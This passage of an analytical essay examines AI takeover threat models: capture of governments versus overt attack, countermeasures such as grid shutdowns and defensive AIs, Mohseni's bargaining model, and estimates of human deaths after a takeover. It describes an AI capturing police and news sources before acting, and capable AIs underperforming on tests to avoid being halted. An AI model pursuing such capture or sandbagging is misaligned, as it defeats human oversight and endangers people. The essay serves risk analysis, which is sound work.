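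The last option is to use AI against the rogue AI. People could release simple programs that copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or programs that find it and delete it. Vermeer considers both ideas speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

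An AI that still depended on people and large data centres would be a much easier target. Vermeer notes that where authorities can identify specific targets, they might cut the power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using a pulse. That would do far less damage, and it might be enough against a dependent AI. But a captured government wouldn't give the order. Somebody else, such as a regional government, a grid operator or a court, would need the legal authority and physical means to give it, and a way to issue it that didn't pass through systems the AI ran.

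### Help from other AIs

People might also have powerful AIs of their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

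Buterin applies this to the biological attack that ends the scenario. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quickly telling people they were infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. He still expects an AI-designed epidemic to harm people, but a high chance that the attack would partly fail should deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

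Buterin names three preconditions for such defences. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. These are reasonable conditions for resisting an attack, but a capture would remove them, so his argument is much stronger against an overt attack than against a capture. If he is right, an AI that wanted power would have more reason to capture police forces and news sources before it tried anything violent.

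Buterin proposes defending against manipulation by giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A politician facing a brilliant persuader would then have the help of an analyst almost as brilliant. He admits that equipping everyone in time would be very difficult, but thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and key programmers would be more achievable. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

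Other AIs could help undo a capture by taking over the suspect system's work. A grid company with a trustworthy substitute ready could replace a suspect system in days instead of spending a year retraining engineers, which would make it much easier to act on a suspicion.

This depends on the other AIs being nearly as capable as the leader and loyal to people, unlike the American and Chinese systems that make a deal in *AI 2027*. Buterin says that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread and worries about hostility to openly available models. Spreading capabilities would preserve a balance of power, but it would also give dangerous tools to more people. He would respond by making societies harder to attack instead of trying to catch every attacker. Whether this is worth the risk depends largely on how quickly the filters, sensors and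 secure software could be put in place.

### Four cases compared

Whether capture is easier to undo than an attack depends on how far each has gone. A capture is partial while some institution that could force the AI out, such as a court, an army or a foreign government, remains outside its control, and complete once none does. Even after a complete capture, the AI could still need the people who work in these institutions.

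A failed attack would leave people alarmed and largely free to respond, but they might act against the wrong enemy. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that blamed a rival state could start a war and leave the AI running. A partial capture would do less damage than a failed attack, but people would have less reason to accept the sacrifices needed to end it.

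| Case | Would people notice? | Could people undo it? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | Yes, but they might blame a state or criminals | They could probably remove the AI, but not bring back the dead | Whether they identify the attacker and find its remaining copies before it tries again |
| Successful attack | Yes, but probably too late | No, if it killed nearly everyone; otherwise only if the survivors could still cut off what the AI needs | How many people survive, what they control, and whether the AI can run without them |
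| Partial capture | Perhaps, from slanted advice or ignored instructions | Yes, at a cost that rises with time | Whether people outside the AI's control hold a chokepoint and have something to replace the AI with |
| Complete capture | Possibly never | Perhaps, while the AI still needs people | Whether enough of the workers it needs find out and stop work together before it can replace them |

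## Would people be spared once the AI no longer needed them?

An AI that had captured every major power would still need most people alive to work, but perhaps only until it had built something to replace them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, almost everyone dies within a year of the AI becoming able to manage without people. Thompson's self-interested ruler stops taxing people and takes everything once it can earn nearly as much without them.

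In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni points out that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Many of those that remain are kept for pleasure riding. He also describes a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies its energy, after it acquired another way to do what the mitochondrion had done.

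Unlike horses, which couldn't foresee being replaced by tractors or bargain for their upkeep afterward, people might be able to do both. Much therefore depends on what they could get while the AI still needed them, and whether it would last.

### Worse terms as the AI becomes independent

As the AI's independence, θ, rises, the AI loses less by giving people less. Mohseni proves that the share of resources people agree to can fall as θ rises but never increases.

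The table applies his model to the earlier example, in which AI makes resources four times as productive and a breakdown would cut human welfare from 0.63 to 0.25. The two sides have equal bargaining power.

| Independence of the AI (θ) | Share of resources people get | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 per cent | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 32 per cent | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 25 per cent | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 13 per cent | 0.41 |
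| 0.9 or more | No deal | 0.25 |

People gain from AI while it is less than half independent. Beyond that point they are worse off than before AI existed, even though nobody has broken an agreement. The table is optimistic because only θ changes. Mohseni follows a path on which the AI's bargaining power and the damage a breakdown would do to people also rise. On that path, people become worse off than before AI existed when it is only about a third independent, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until it is about two-thirds independent. He chose the path as an illustration and didn't estimate it from data.

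An AI could promise to go on paying people 38 per cent after it stopped needing them, but nothing would make it keep the promise. The same problem appears in theories of war. A country whose power is growing can't credibly promise to respect today's borders once it is stronger, so its neighbour may attack before then. In Mohseni's version, people can halt the AI's progress towards independence after a first period, and they do so if they expect worse terms later. Halting can leave both sides worse off, since a more capable AI might produce enough to make everybody richer.

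He calculated how often this would happen for 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. If the AI cared nothing for people, they halted the transition in 65 per cent of cases even though both sides could have gained by continuing. If it put a weight of 0.8 on human welfare and 0.2 on its own goal, they halted it in 86 per cent. Partial care led to more halts because it improved the terms people already had, which gave them more to lose. The wasteful halts disappeared only when the weight on human welfare reached about 0.995. These percentages depend on the numbers he picked, but they show that a fairly kind AI wouldn't necessarily make the transition easier.

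People also have to know when to halt. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs gain by doing badly in tests, whether or not they are misaligned. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI and the test catches one concealment in five, the AI will hide its ability when the disadvantages of hiding it come to less than 80. He recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people. That is harder to fake than a test score because an inspector can count the staff in a chip factory, although a captured government would choose the inspectors.

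Even people who saw the danger might fail to act together. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the European conquest of North America. Native leaders understood that Europeans threatened their independence, but a leader who was losing a war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his enemies would then turn to the French. Mohseni's analysis of halting treats humanity as one party, so it leaves out this problem.

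He concludes that people should bind the AI to future terms while they can still stop it, because any later agreement would reflect its greater power. Alexander discusses one such arrangement, an amnesty in which a government or company would reward misaligned AIs that gave themselves up, perhaps with a data centre and free electricity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped Alexander with these scenarios, worried mainly that people would break the bargain. An amnesty might appeal to an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon, but one that already controlled several ministries would have much less reason to accept.

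### When people have nothing left to offer

Once θ reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about people gains nothing from them, and every acre or kilowatt it leaves them is a loss. Mohseni finds that only people's ability to damage the AI, or the AI's care for them, could then protect them.

In the example, the threat of damage alone would keep people as well off as before AI only if they could destroy more than a quarter of the AI's full output. If they could destroy only 5 per cent, the AI would leave them less than 5 per cent of the resources to avoid a fight. After a complete capture, the armed forces would follow the AI's orders, so people could do damage only through sabotage or revolt.

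The amount of care required depends on what people cost. Let α be the weight the AI puts on human welfare, so that 1 − α is the weight on its own goal. Let κ be its capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with all the resources. Leaving people the share *x*ₕ, which makes them as well off as before AI, costs it κ*x*ₕ of its goal and produces human welfare of *b*. The AI is willing only if α*b* is more than (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, so

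α > κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + *b*).

With *x*ₕ at 0.25 and *b* at 0.63, the AI spares people only if α exceeds 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.8 when κ is 10, and 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required α rises with κ in any units. If each unit of resources keeps becoming more valuable to the AI, people will be safe only if it is almost perfectly aligned, and an AI that well aligned is unlikely to have taken over.

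Mohseni calls this assumption the premise of insatiable goals, and it may be false. An AI might want something it could finish or have enough of, such as a proof of a particular theorem or a secure place to run. He solved the model at 294 points where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could hurt people badly. The median care required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 when the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability. The AI would also give up less by caring for people if technology made the land and energy they use more productive as quickly as it made the AI more capable, though people can't live on arbitrarily little food.

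Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, thinks keeping people alive would use almost none of the resources an AI could eventually reach in space. It would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and he puts the long-run loss at well under one billionth of those resources. If a billionth replaces the quarter in Mohseni's formula, the AI needs to put a weight of only about two millionths on human welfare to spare people, even with κ at 1,000.

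Mohseni and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about how much an AI would give up by sparing people. Mohseni considers what it would take to give people lives as good as the ones they had before AI, out of a fixed stock of resources that both people and the AI want. Greenblatt considers only what survival would take, which could mean living in a shelter while the oceans boil, and compares that with the resources of other galaxies. His comparison is the better one for an AI that values distant resources as much as nearby ones. An AI in a hurry, or one that cared only about what happened on Earth, would give up much more by sparing people.

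An AI might also care about the wrong thing. It might have learned to value people's reported satisfaction, which it could raise more easily by changing the reports than by improving people's lives. In Mohseni's model, an AI that puts a weight of 0.9 on such a measure, when only half of the measure tracks real welfare, behaves as if its weight on people were 0.82.

### Reasons to leave people alone

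Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them. His *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes letting AI agents own property and make contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly instead of deceiving the people who might switch them off. In the discussion that follows it, he argues that if AIs released a pandemic while people still controlled the physical world, they would cause a recession and invite retaliation from the survivors. Releasing one later would be easier to get away with but would achieve less, because people who controlled nothing wouldn't be in the way. Hunter-gatherers, for example, hardly ever obstruct anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

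Barnett's argument is convincing when the reason to kill people would be to remove a threat. It is even stronger after a successful capture, because the AI has already dealt with the threat by taking over the governments. But hunter-gatherers have lost a great deal of land to farmers, loggers and miners who had nothing against them. Barnett himself raises a similar objection, that people kill wild animals by clearing forests, but he doubts that AIs would treat people this way. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without touching what they live on. He adds that it could harm them without violence, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

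One critic of Barnett's proposal expects bargaining to turn into extortion. An AI could offer not to release a pandemic in return for a large payment, and another could make the same offer five minutes later. As people had less to give and less power to fight back, the AIs would demand more in return for peace, until they offered people only a painless death for not resisting. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much wealth that even then people would be no worse off than if AI had never existed, and people could still have a comfortable retirement. This requires the AIs to let people keep some of that wealth. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people shares wealth with them only if they can offer or threaten something.

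The same critic argues that laws work partly because nearly all judges, police officers and soldiers care about doing what others think is right. A society of agents that followed rules only when doing so benefited them would need something else to keep the enforcers honest. Barnett thinks such norms spread because they helped people cooperate, and therefore expects AIs facing similar problems to adopt similar ones. That could happen among many AIs able to punish one another. Such norms are much less likely to protect people from an AI that had captured the police and the courts, because that AI would have to enforce the law against itself.

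Alexander asks why Native American nations still have some land and rights in the United States, although they lost their wars with Europeans long ago. He gives these reasons:

- *Ethics*: enough Europeans took their side or were squeamish about genocide.
- *Damage*: they could do more harm in a last fight than their remaining land is worth.
- *Coalitions*: other minorities would fear for their own rights if the government revoked those of Native Americans.

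An AI might have no ethical objection to harming people, and people would be less able to do damage as it grew stronger. Alexander considers coalitions the unpredictable factor. If many AIs with different goals shared one legal system, some might defend people's rights to protect their own. Europeans sometimes allied with Native nations, but at other times joined together to enslave or kill them. AIs might similarly find it easy to agree on a rule that excluded only humans. Kokotajlo gave such legal coexistence about a 5 per cent chance of working.

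Coalitions would also need a variety of members. Alexander describes a world in which three to ten companies train the leading models and every copy of a model has the same values. The copies wouldn't need a constitution to live with one another, and each company's model would deal with the others by treaty, as countries do. A single AI that had captured every government would have no minorities to worry about.

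Several AIs that all cared a little about people might still neglect them. Mohseni shows that each would prefer to leave the giving to the others, since all of them benefit from a gift to people no matter which AI makes it. The AIs that gave least would also grow fastest. In his model, a single AI that has resources and cares too little about people is enough to bring people's share back down to the pre-AI level or below, however much the others care.

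### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that about half of people would die after a takeover, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, combining three causes of death. His notes for Redwood Research give these rough figures. The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion, such as boiling the oceans or dismantling the Earth | 15 per cent | About 30 per cent of people die on average, including the extinctions |
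| An active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4 per cent | An 8 per cent chance of many deaths, including the extinctions |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and killing to keep power | 5 per cent | About 25 per cent of people die on average |

For the industrial figure, Greenblatt starts from an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a tiny motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from its own preferences or from trade with others who cared about people, including alien civilisations it met later. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a tiny motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing rivals it couldn't coordinate with, or never got round to sparing people. Together these leave about a 70 per cent chance that people are spared. He raises this to 75 per cent because the AI might care more than a little or might not want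 to expand quickly.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that the AI cares at least a little about people. A reader who found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible nevertheless put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that anyone who could make an AI value real human lives would probably have prevented the takeover. With 12.5 per cent in place of 85, the 70 per cent chance falls to 10, and nearly everyone dies in most takeovers. No experiment has measured the chance of such care in an AI capable of taking over.

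Another reader expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or kill them all. Armies, hospitals and power grids also limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. The reader compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill around half the people on board.

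This reader gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. These figures look much more hopeful than Greenblatt's, but they seem to include futures in which no takeover happens. The reader puts expected deaths *given* a takeover at 89 per cent. That matches the other figures if the chance of a takeover is 29 + 8 = 37 per cent and about half of people die in the middle case:

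(29 + 0.5 × 8)/37 ≈ 0.89.

The chance of extinction or something close to it, given a takeover, is then 29/37, or about 78 per cent, roughly three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone. This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which is a serious omission because a capture needn't provoke the fight the reader expects. People would still be at risk later, after losing the armies and governments they could have fought with.

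Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates imply that most people would survive about half of AI takeovers. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent. He added a 9 per cent chance that most people would die from other effects of rapid change, such as a more destructive war. His 46 per cent chance that humanity would ruin its future also included non-lethal disasters, such as a permanent dystopia. He wrote down these figures after some listeners misread the ones he had given on a podcast. Fortune (2023) reported those earlier figures as perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died, and something closer to a 50 per cent chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level.

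Christiano asked people to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. In a reply, another researcher also thought that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers, but suggested that the two sets of numbers were similar mostly because such guesses convey so little information.

None of these estimates includes a term for how much the AI needs people. Greenblatt comes closest when he remarks that sparing people might help the AI keep human allies during a transition. He also thinks that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to secure power any other way. An AI that still needed people would often be weaker, so its dependence would favor sparing people while its weakness would favor killing more of them. A reader suggested to Christiano that people might survive because they were still useful for a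 while, or because the AI was partly aligned. He answered that their survival depended mainly on the AI caring a little. Mohseni includes dependence but doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is.

As a rough calculation, suppose the AI's dependence on people prevented every death in the last row of the table. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction would fall from about 25 to 20 per cent, and expected deaths would fall from half of humanity to about a third. The remaining deaths come mostly from industrial expansion, which the AI could carry out once it no longer needed anyone. Any larger reduction would have to come from what happened while the AI still needed people.

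### The value of a delay

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes estimates by David Dalrymple that imply a gap of 5 to 19 years between losing control and extinction. Five more years for eight billion people is 40 billion years of life, which would matter a great deal even if nothing else changed.

The delay would matter far more if people could use it to regain control. If they had a 3 per cent chance of doing so each year (an invented figure), their total chance would be 14 per cent over 5 years and 37 per cent over 15. But the yearly chance would probably shrink as machines took over the work people could refuse to do. If it halved every year, the total would stay below 6 per cent however long the delay lasted. Ten years in which the AI still needed tens of millions of workers would therefore give people a much better chance than ten years in which it needed a few thousand.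 Dalrymple calls the loss of control "irrecoverable", and if he is right, people would gain only the extra years of life.

The published estimates mostly don't show how long after a takeover any deaths would come. Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so an AI that waited two decades to kill everyone would count the same as one that did it on the first day. Christiano's probability that most people die covers the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. It would miss a population that died out slowly after that, and the ten years start only when people have already lost most of their leverage.

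Mohseni proposes that people use the time to develop ways of checking an AI's values, enforcing its promises and giving it goals that it can satisfy. But the AI might already control the companies and universities where this research would take place, and it could slow the work just by recommending that the money go elsewhere.
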